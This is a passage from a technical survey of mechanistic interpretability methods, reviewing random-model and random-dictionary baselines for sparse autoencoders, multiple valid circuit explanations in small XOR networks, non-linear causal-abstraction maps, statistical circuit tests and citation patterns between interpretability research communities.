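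The mix of latents explains this result. The shuffled transformer had more latents tied to a single token, and a description such as "active on the token 'span'" is easy to write and apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every single-token latent scores 0.9, while the others score 0.6 in the trained transformer and 0.3 in the shuffled one. If 30% of the trained transformer's latents and 60% of the shuffled one's are tied to single tokens, the medians are 0.6 and 0.9. The shuffled transformer has the higher median even though its latents score no higher within either kind. Bricken and colleagues separated the two kinds and found that, among latents not tied to a single token, those from the trained transformer scored higher, and those from the shuffled one did about as badly as ordinary neurons.

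The trained transformer had a built-in advantage on the measures that favoured it. A latent affects the next token through the transformer's output weights, which the researchers had shuffled in the random baseline, so its effects there would look random however good the latent was. Part of the human rating also depended on those effects. Still, a latent's effects are good evidence about the trained transformer. The SAE was not trained on the model's output, so if a latent that activates on Arabic script also makes Arabic characters more likely, that match must come from the model. Removing this latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

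### Random transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters

Heap and colleagues made the same comparison on models much larger than a one-layer transformer, the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several layers of each model, with 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions and 32 latents active at a time. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them and take the fuzzing test. They used five versions of each Pythia model.

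| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Did the same but kept the trained matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens |
| Step 0 | Used the model as it was before training |
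| Control | Kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the model could not recognize the token |

The researchers scored each latent by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 when the descriptions separate correct from incorrect examples perfectly and 0.5 when they do no better than chance. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The researchers did not establish why the gap narrowed, but scores rose with model size for every version except the control. They suspected this was because the SAEs also grew, so each latent had less to cover and was easier to describe.

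If the gap continues to narrow as models grow, the score will be least informative for the models that researchers most want to understand, but a model with 6.9 billion parameters is far too small to show whether the gap will keep narrowing.

The explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random versions, and often much lower for the control. The results held with ten times as much training data and across a range of dictionary sizes. The researchers also trained a deliberately poor SAE, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time, on a model with about a billion parameters. It reconstructed the activations much worse than the other SAEs did, yet its auto-interpretability scores were similar. The score was therefore insensitive to the quality of the SAE as well as to whether the model had been trained.

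#### Counting the tokens a latent responds to

The paper's list of randomly drawn latents shows details that the scores concealed. One latent from layer 20 of a random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Another, from layer 28, responded to the letters "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname "Dovlatov".

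Heap and colleagues measured this with *token entropy*. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 in base 2. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones, where it was usually lower.

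High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the control had high entropy throughout. Its latents responded to many tokens for no reason that Llama could describe. The trained version of the largest model differed in having a group of latents with both high entropy and high auto-interpretability scores. In the random versions, the more tokens a latent covered, the lower its description scored. The researchers call the measure preliminary. They tested only Pythia models and relied on one model to write and judge the descriptions.

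Heap and colleagues first circulated their paper in 2025 as "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". When they presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, they had changed the title to refer to the metrics. The new title fits the evidence better. They state explicitly that they do not claim sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones.

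### Why a random transformer has describable latents

A random network does not destroy the structure of its input. Suppose that an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the feature directions from the columns of D to those of WD but leaves the strengths in z unchanged. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore find the same sparse features that were in x. In a transformer, every occurrence of "Stark" begins as the same vector, so the word can still be recognizable many layers later in a random network. The control breaks this link between a token and its vector, and its scores fell to chance.

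Real networks have nonlinear steps, which this derivation leaves out. Heap and colleagues tested a small random network on synthetic data with 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions. An SAE could describe the input data much more sparsely than random noise with the same mean and spread. After both passed through the network, the difference was much smaller because the noise had become easier to describe sparsely. Random networks may thus add sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers left open which effect matters more in language models.

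On this account, the SAE of a random transformer may accurately describe a network that does little more than pass on which words are in its input. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that this is a kind of computation. But it is a mistake to cite a high score as evidence that a *trained* model's latents reflect something it learned.

Heap and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen and others in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are sparse and often line up with single words. For example, anything that responds to the rare word "serendipitous" also responds to a concept. A knight fork depends on where several pieces stand, so no single move in the record of a game identifies it. A model has to compute it from the moves, which a random network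 is unlikely to do. The chess result therefore suggests that random baselines are most informative when the property of interest is not already visible in the input.

### Random dictionaries for a trained model

In the experiments described so far, the researchers randomized the model and trained the SAE as usual. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead keeps the model's trained weights and randomizes part of the SAE.

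#### Synthetic data with known features

The paper first tests whether a well-trained SAE finds the right features when those features are known. The team created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations as sparse sums of them, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct L0, neither of which is known for a real model. They then counted how many true directions had a close match among the SAE's directions.

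When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK recovered only 3. TopK recovered 99.9%, so recovering the features was possible. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative descriptions.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

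The distribution of feature frequencies helps to explain how an SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct the data fairly well. The researchers drew the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵·⁵ to 10⁻¹·², so the most common tenth of the features accounts for about 63% of all activity (1 − 10⁻⁰·⁴³). An SAE gains little explained variance from learning the rare features, although a researcher looking for signs of unusual behaviour might care about them most.

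The synthetic features were independent, whereas real ones are correlated. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, and all four designs had high explained variance. But TopK's advantage didn't carry over to real language models, where partly random versions did nearly as well as the fully trained one.

#### Freezing parts of the SAE

A real model has no known features to check against, so the researchers trained three kinds of baseline SAE with some parts fixed at random values.

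- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. Only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, can learn.
- The *frozen encoder* has random weights that determine what activates each latent. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions, and training can change them only as long as each one keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

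Most of the experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In the paper's main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder baseline and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. The paper's table shows averages of three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

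| Measure | Score with no information | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0 | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.5 | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | about 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder kept most of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing in probing, but only about a quarter of it in editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE in editing but scored lower in probing than the frozen decoder.

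The sparse probing result is the most convincing because the frozen decoder is plainly random and did almost as well as the trained SAE. The researchers point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. Choosing the best of 73,728 latents is a powerful search, so a good score for the winner is little evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

Causal editing also involves a search, because the test trains a mask to select which latents to transfer from "Tokyo" to "Paris", much as distributed alignment search looks for a direction that produces the desired answer. Some of the success may therefore come from the mask and not from the latents. In the two other settings, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, hardly better than an edit that does nothing. The close agreement between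 trained and frozen SAEs in those settings is therefore uninformative.

#### How random the soft-frozen decoder is

The researchers treat the soft-frozen decoder as nearly random. They calculated that an arbitrary feature has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within reach of any of the 73,728 directions. They suggest that SAEs reduce their loss by making tiny adjustments to random directions, and report that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most of its directions had hardly moved, and finished at 0.86.

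The 0.8 limit on cosine similarity lets a direction in a soft-frozen SAE turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. A latent that starts out perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The calculation rules out an exact match with a feature but not a strong resemblance, so a soft-frozen SAE may have learned a good deal about the model.

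The researchers also tried tighter limits. A minimum similarity of 0.95 lets a direction turn by only 18 degrees. Under this limit, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637, but both stayed well above guessing. Such a direction can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.31 to a feature, which is far above chance.

Auto-interpretability scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen baseline's encoder learns freely, so its score of 0.87 shows that latents can be easy to describe even if their directions have moved little from random ones. The frozen-encoder baseline, which tests more directly whether random activation patterns look meaningful, scored much lower. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

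That 30% is still interesting. Each of these latents is a random direction with a threshold, so it responds to the inputs furthest along that direction. Those inputs often share a theme, as in the studies by Szegedy and colleagues and by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

#### How large the differences were

The paper's summary that frozen baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. Its appendix compares five frozen variants with the trained SAE across two SAE designs and three model layers, giving 30 comparisons for each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for sparse probing and in 20 for causal editing. On layer 19 of Gemma, a trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.806 in sparse probing and the best baseline scored 0.758. With only three training runs per variant, the tests could have missed other real differences.

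Training an SAE therefore helps, though often less than the absolute scores suggest. For example, a trained SAE gets a probing score of 0.72, while random directions get 0.69. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation and not as a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design train the three baselines on the same data, repeat the runs where feasible, and report the gap on each measure separately instead of declaring a pass or a fail. The results don't support a stronger claim in the paper's appendix, citing Heap and colleagues, that SAEs find "spurious" features in random transformers. A latent for the word "Stark" is not spurious, since the random model's activations do carry that information.

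### A random model and a random dictionary

The two kinds of baseline are easy to confuse because both give similar scores where one might expect different ones. They support different conclusions.

| | Random model | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers randomize | The transformer's weights | Part of the SAE |
| Studies | Bricken and colleagues, Heap and colleagues | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* |
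| Conclusion if a score hardly changes | The score is not evidence that the latents reflect something the model learned | The score is not evidence that the SAE found the particular directions the model uses |
| Closest precedent | Randomizing the weights behind saliency maps, and probing untrained networks | Comparing neurons, or directions found by probes, with random directions |

An SAE can do well against one baseline and badly against the other. An SAE trained on a random transformer might find the exact direction of every token, and easily beat a random dictionary, without revealing anything that a model learned. A trained model may have learned a great deal, but almost any large dictionary, even a random one, may be enough to read some of it.

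### Which earlier work the researchers used

Heap and colleagues were late in adopting a known test. They credited the 2018 saliency paper, whose weight randomization exposed the weakness of the auto-interpretability score with essentially no change. Bricken and colleagues had already run a version of the test in 2023, when MI researchers were only beginning to use SAEs on language models. The lesson about the score was in the appendix of their paper, but more than a year passed before Heap and colleagues made it the main finding of a study.

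The reason for the high scores has a closer precedent in Hewitt and Liang's work on probes. Their probes did well on an untrained network because its vectors still identified each word, and single-token latents are easy to describe for the same reason. Token entropy also serves a similar purpose to selectivity, since both help show how far a result goes beyond recognizing a word. Heap and colleagues took their test from research on saliency maps. They cite neither the control task nor Zhang and Bowman's earlier comparison with untrained networks, and seem to have worked out the diagnosis independently of research on probes.

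*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* cites Heap and colleagues but not the 2018 paper its title recalls, nor any of the earlier comparisons with random directions. Its baselines, which freeze part of an SAE and train the rest, have no direct counterpart in the work on saliency maps or probes. The paper traces the underlying problem to the mathematics of sparse dictionaries, where theorists had shown that many different dictionaries can fit the same data unless certain conditions hold. The failure is therefore new to interpretability, though it resembles the older ones and those theorists had reason to expect it.

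## 2025–2026: Circuits and causal explanations found in random networks

Researchers turned to interventions because correlational evidence had misled them, but work on subspace patching showed that a successful intervention can also mislead. In 2025 two teams studied the more general question of whether only one explanation can pass a causal test. In small networks, more than one explanation usually passed, and with flexible enough methods researchers could fit an explanation to a network with random weights.

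### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit. They tried the two usual ways of finding a mechanistic explanation.

In one approach, the researchers began by looking for circuits. They tested each candidate by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained, and 85 circuits still gave the right answer on every input. They then interpreted each of these circuits by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron, so that the gates were consistent with the activations and with one another. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 536 per circuit.

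One neuron can be interpreted as several logic gates, depending on which activations are counted as 0 and which as 1. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe, one hidden neuron is least active when both inputs are 1 and most active when both are 0. With a cutoff of −0.003, the neuron is off only when both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. With a cutoff of 0.321, it is on only when both are 0, which makes it a NOR gate. The rest of the circuit can be interpreted consistently either way.

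The other route starts with an algorithm. XOR can be written as "A or B, and not both", which has two intermediate values, "A or B" and "not both". Researchers look for neurons that hold these values, then swap the neurons' activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas on the first network. They found 159 minimal mappings from formula to neurons, including some for each formula, that had perfect interchange accuracy, meaning every swap produced the predicted output. A perfect score on this causal test therefore did not identify which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

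These counts exaggerate the disagreement. In the network described in detail, four of the 56 possible formulas passed. Two of them, "A or B, and not both" and one that amounts to "neither both nor none", map onto the same pairs of neurons and differ only in whether they name a value or its opposite. The 85 circuits may also include some that are a smaller working circuit plus a few spare connections. But NAND and NOR are different accounts of the same neuron, and Méloux and colleagues report that selecting the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

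As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The counts of circuit interpretations are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

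When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A network that computes more functions may have less spare capacity, so large models that do many things might have fewer competing explanations than these small networks. Nobody can enumerate a large model's circuits to check this. Méloux and colleagues did examine a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network could have many more.

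Networks with random weights that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations. These explanations are not false positives, since the networks did compute the gate, but they show that training does not cause the multiplicity.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may be content with any explanation that works, and physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. Having several explanations matters more to someone who claims to have found *the* circuit, a phrase Méloux and colleagues collected from several well-known papers.

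### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates a layer's activation vector, swaps some of the new coordinates between two inputs, and rotates the result back. The theory behind it, causal abstraction, counts an algorithm as a description of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Nothing in that definition requires a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any reversible function φ instead:

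1. Compute φ(h) for the current input and φ(h_source) for the other input.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of φ(h) with those of φ(h_source).
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to the result, put it back into the network, and let the network finish.

"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" (2025) proves that any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task, if there is no limit on the alignment map φ. This map relates the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. It also assumes that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

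Informally, φ can work as a lookup table. No two inputs share an activation, so φ can map each activation to the intermediate value the algorithm would have computed for that input. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The network needs to do little more than give each input a distinct activation and be able to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

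The theorem does not show that anyone could find such a function in practice, so the researchers trained some. They first trained networks with three layers of 16 units to decide whether two statements, x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, are both true or both false, and the networks got over 99% right. DAS with rotations matched the networks to an algorithm that works out both equalities first, but the match was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. An analyst might conclude that the network no longer used the equalities by the third layer. But when φ was itself a small reversible neural network, interchange accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. With the most complex φ, accuracy exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights, on a task with two possible answers.

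The maps could not fit every algorithm. For one that copies the first input and computes the answer from there, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their φ. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists for any algorithm, but a search of modest size may not find it.

Their second task was the names task from the work on subspace patching, tested on Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with every model, and the alignment was perfect in every model with random weights. The largest model began to solve the task at about training step 3,000. With an eight-layer φ, its interchange accuracy was nearly perfect from the start of training. With a rotation, accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and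 approached perfection only when the model was fully trained.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes too far when it says that Sutter and colleagues proved that existing methods can produce explanations for random networks. Their theorem assumes a network that solves the task. Their evidence about random networks is experimental, and the perfect scores in those experiments required non-linear maps, which most studies do not use.

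Testing a map on names absent from its training data should expose this problem. When Sutter and colleagues did this with φ, interchange accuracy was low, probably because the flexible map had learned how to make the model produce particular names. Makelov and colleagues had run a similar test on their directions, using new names and templates. Rotations are safer, but their interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task.

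Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and good evidence shows that networks sometimes store information this way. If researchers allow any map, almost every hypothesis fits. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise, and advise researchers to decide case by case whether they have reason to expect a linear representation.

### Why random BERT is the easy case

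*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, as the 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon did.

Its demonstration on BERT with random weights is the easy case, because the usual correction for multiple tests removes the correlations. Harder cases are those in which an effect is large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network. To detect them, the researchers run the same analysis on B randomized copies of the network and compute

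p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

In a test with 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of a trained BERT model predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Hewitt and Liang had reached much the same conclusion about ELMo in 2019 using untrained networks, but without a significance test.

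The researchers call this correction a low bar. A network that beats its randomized copies has learned something relevant, but that does not show which explanation of it is right. Nearly all of the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network would probably pass, since a random network of that size rarely computes XOR. Stricter tests compare the network with a copy in which only one block is randomized, or with a partly trained version, and each answers a different question.

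The cases above include a possible example of each of the paper's four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Uncorrected correlations with sentiment in random BERT | Ordinary statistical practice |
| Misspecification | Rotations that fit the third layer badly, if that layer stores the equalities non-linearly | A wider class of explanations |
| Non-identifiability | Many circuits and algorithms for one XOR network | Fewer permitted explanations, or more informative interventions |
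| Measured quantity does not match the claim | Taking a probe's success on random BERT to mean that BERT computes sentiment | A randomized baseline |

The remedies can conflict. Sutter and colleagues widened the class of maps until it fit every layer, which also made it fit random networks.

### Two components that do the same job

The paper identifies two sources of non-identifiability: *underspecification*, when there is not enough evidence to choose among the permitted explanations, and *overdetermination*, when several pathways in the network can each produce the behaviour on their own.

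A worked example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has an input X that is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A (set it to 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B (set it to 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing component A or component B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for the smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour will find that either A or B suffices, depending on where the search starts, because the two are the same size and exactly symmetrical.

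In the last row of the table, setting A to 1 changes the output when X is 0, so B cannot be the whole explanation. Only the circuit that contains both components predicts every row. Setting A to 1 is an interchange intervention, since it gives A the value it would have on another input, and here it works better than removal.

The researchers chose that intervention because they knew how the network was built. In a large model, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that tell them apart is an open problem. A 2023 study found redundancy in language models, which can compensate for the removal of a component that seemed important, and named it the "hydra effect." Interchange interventions don't guarantee success either, as the XOR network showed.

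According to the paper, underspecification mainly affects predictive methods such as probes, and overdetermination mainly affects causal ones. The flexible maps do not fit this division. They belong to a causal method, but the problem is that it permits too many maps, and the obvious remedy is to restrict them.

### Statistical tests for a circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) had already offered a practical response by turning three informal ideals for a circuit into statistical tests.

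- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often on examples of the task.
- *Independence*: when the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- *Minimality*: every connection in the circuit should matter. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its connections, and record how much the performance changes. Removing a real connection should usually change it more. Testing many connections calls for a correction like the one missing from the salmon study, and they apply it.

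The tests covered six published circuits, two that researchers had built into small models by hand and four that they had discovered in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (completing a function's documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
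| Indirect object identification (the names task) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a date range with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

These failures are less damning than they look. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse, not by how much, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse will fail. Passing can also mean little, because each test assumes the circuit is ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a poor circuit could pass when there are few examples.

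Shi and colleagues therefore also compare a circuit with random circuits from the same model. Users can make this test harder by changing how they draw the random circuits. The researchers conclude that the four discovered circuits are far from random subnetworks but could be much better. Removing 20% of the connections from two of them hardly affected how well they matched the model.

The tests do not remove the ambiguity caused by redundancy. In the example with two copies of X, a circuit with only A fails independence, because B still performs the whole task after A is removed. A circuit with both fails minimality, because either can be removed without effect. No circuit in that network meets all three ideals, so a failed test may reflect how the network works rather than a careless search.

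### An audit of stated assumptions

Any causal claim about a circuit rests on assumptions. For example, a claim based on activation patching assumes that the circuit includes every relevant pathway and that the patch did not activate a dormant one. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that MI papers should state such assumptions, as economists do when they make causal claims. They want researchers to state whether their claim is causal, explain why the evidence would identify the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one, and describe what would change if the assumptions failed.

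To show the need, they audited ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probing, with one person classifying the papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Eight relied wholly or partly on a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, in place of an argument that the score identifies the mechanism. The two that kept the score separate from that argument were both written to expose failures of existing methods, and one was the study by Makelov and colleagues.

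Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers, and reported that none had a dedicated section. This is weak evidence, because the coders worked from each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and an abstract could hardly reveal a section in the main text. When the coders judged how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed on 57% of papers, with a Cohen's κ of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take this to mean that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but a vague coding rule would also produce low agreement.

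The ten-paper audit is better evidence, although it too has faults. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and do not claim to estimate how common the problem is. They also mistakenly say that Bricken and colleagues studied features from GPT-2 rather than a one-layer transformer. They did not audit any XAI papers, so their results do not show that MI researchers are worse at this than others.

### What interventions inherited from probes

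Flexible maps have the same problem that Hewitt and Liang found with powerful probes. In both cases a trained tool has too much capacity, and the remedies are to limit that capacity and compare the results with a control. Sutter and colleagues say they are reviving the debate over probes, and they cite both sides of it. Sutter's co-author Tiago Pimentel took part in that debate in 2020. The group also notes that Aryaman Arora and colleagues applied Hewitt and Liang's control to causal abstraction in 2024, a year after DAS appeared, so the field adopted a known test somewhat late.

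A probe only reads activations, so at worst it reports information that the network does not use. An intervention that uses a flexible map also writes activations back into the network, and can make a random model that cannot do the names task give the right names. The correct output then looks like evidence of a working mechanism, which is why a successful intervention seemed so much more convincing than an accurate probe.

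Hooker and colleagues had already warned about redundant inputs, but they were deleting pixels. Researchers who study components can set them to new values as well as remove them, and doing so exposed the second copy in the example with A and B. The older remedy, retraining the network after each deletion, would destroy the mechanism they want to explain.

The closest precedent for the many XOR circuits is the dispute over attention weights, which Méloux and colleagues do not cite. The failure they found is similar but new, and they could not have derived it from that dispute. Jain and Wallace altered the weights to find a second explanation, whereas Méloux and colleagues found thousands in a network they had not altered.

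## Why the failures recurred: citations, communities or methods

There are three possible explanations for why failures in MI resemble older ones. MI researchers may not have known the papers that documented the older failures. They may have known the papers but worked in a separate community, with its own venues and standards of evidence, that did not draw its tests from XAI. Or the new tools may have failed in ways that nobody could have discovered before the tools existed.

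Each explanation can be checked against the cases. If researchers repeated mistakes because they hadn't read the earlier papers, those who made a mistake should not have cited the precedent, and those who knew it should have avoided the mistake. If the separation between the two communities was to blame, outsiders or people with ties to both should have brought in the missing tests, and mechanistic interpretability researchers should have caught their errors sooner once the communities began to mix. If the methods had changed too much, the older tests would have missed the new failures. More than one explanation can be true, and the causes may differ between cases.

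### Who cites the precedents

Four older papers contain warnings relevant to several of the MI cases. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that the images that most strongly activate random directions look as coherent as those that most strongly activate neurons. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomized the weights of image classifiers, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on random labels, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020) called for falsifiable hypotheses. The table shows which of these four papers each of five later papers cites.

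| Later paper | Szegedy 2013 | Adebayo 2018 | Hewitt and Liang 2019 | Leavitt and Morcos 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues, *Zoom In* (2020) | No | No | No | Appeared later |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues, on BERT (2021) | Yes, for another finding | No | No | No |
| Makelov and colleagues, on subspace patching (2023) | Not checked | Yes | No | Not checked |
| Heap and colleagues, on random transformers (2025) | Not checked | Yes | No | Not checked |
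| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) | No | No | Not checked | Not checked |

This small, hand-picked sample leaves out OpenAI's paper on neuron descriptions and Anthropic's first study of SAEs, both of which introduced or popularized tools that later did badly in tests. Four of the five papers in the table exposed a failure, and only *Zoom In* made a claim that was later called into question. The explanation concerns what the people who made the mistakes had read, but the lists mostly show what the critics had read.

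Olah and colleagues cite none of the three precedents that existed in March 2020, but they were familiar with some of the researchers behind them. They thank Christian Szegedy and Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2013 paper. To show that interpretability lacked agreed definitions, they quote a 2019 interview with Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both the 2013 paper and the 2018 paper on saliency maps. Olah had also co-written the 2017 article on feature visualization, which reported that random directions often look interpretable. He therefore knew the main point of the 2013 experiment, whether or not he had that paper in mind.

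A citation is equally weak evidence that someone used a paper. Bolukbasi and colleagues cite the 2013 paper, but not for the result about random directions that they reproduced. They also cite a paper that Hewitt co-wrote and a method developed by Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2018 saliency paper, but they don't cite either researcher's test for misleading explanations.

In the table, the saliency paper appears in two reference lists, from 2023 and 2025, while the control task appears in none of the four checked for it. Three of those four papers are about language models, the kind of network the probing researchers studied, yet two of the three cite the saliency paper, which comes from image research. This pattern fits a field that began with image classifiers. By 2024, though, Arora and colleagues had applied the control task to causal abstraction.

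### Citation studies of XAI and NLP

Two larger citation studies measure how ideas spread between groups of researchers. Both help show how likely MI researchers were to come across the older work, though neither was designed to compare MI with XAI.

Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, started from 5,119 XAI papers and added papers with citation links to more than one of them. This gave a network of 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations. An algorithm sorted the papers into research areas by finding groups that cite one another heavily. For each pair of areas A and B, with n_A and n_B papers, they calculated the share of possible citations that actually occur:

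p = (citations from A to B) / (n_A × n_B)

If a fifth of the papers in A each cite a tenth of the papers in B, then p is 2%. The areas with the lowest totals, called "knowledge silos", included research applying XAI to soil and water data and research on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images. Cunningham and Greene point to a review of COVID-19 image classifiers, which found that methodological flaws made all of them unfit for clinical use. They take this as an example of the harm isolation can do, though we can't tell from a citation count whether isolation caused the flaws.

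They also looked for gaps between areas that ought to be in contact. They used a regression to predict p from the similarity of two areas' texts and of their citation habits, and counted a gap where a pair had far fewer citations than predicted. Several gaps were between research on a method and research that could apply it, such as the gap between computer vision and counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. Others were between areas of medical imaging that studied much the same topic.

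Even XAI researchers therefore did not all read the same literature. One who worked on medical images could miss a relevant warning published elsewhere in the field. The same regression would be a good way to test whether MI and probing research cite each other less than their subject matter predicts. The existing data are poorly suited to it, because the initial collection of papers ended in December 2022, when MI researchers still published mostly on blogs and forums.

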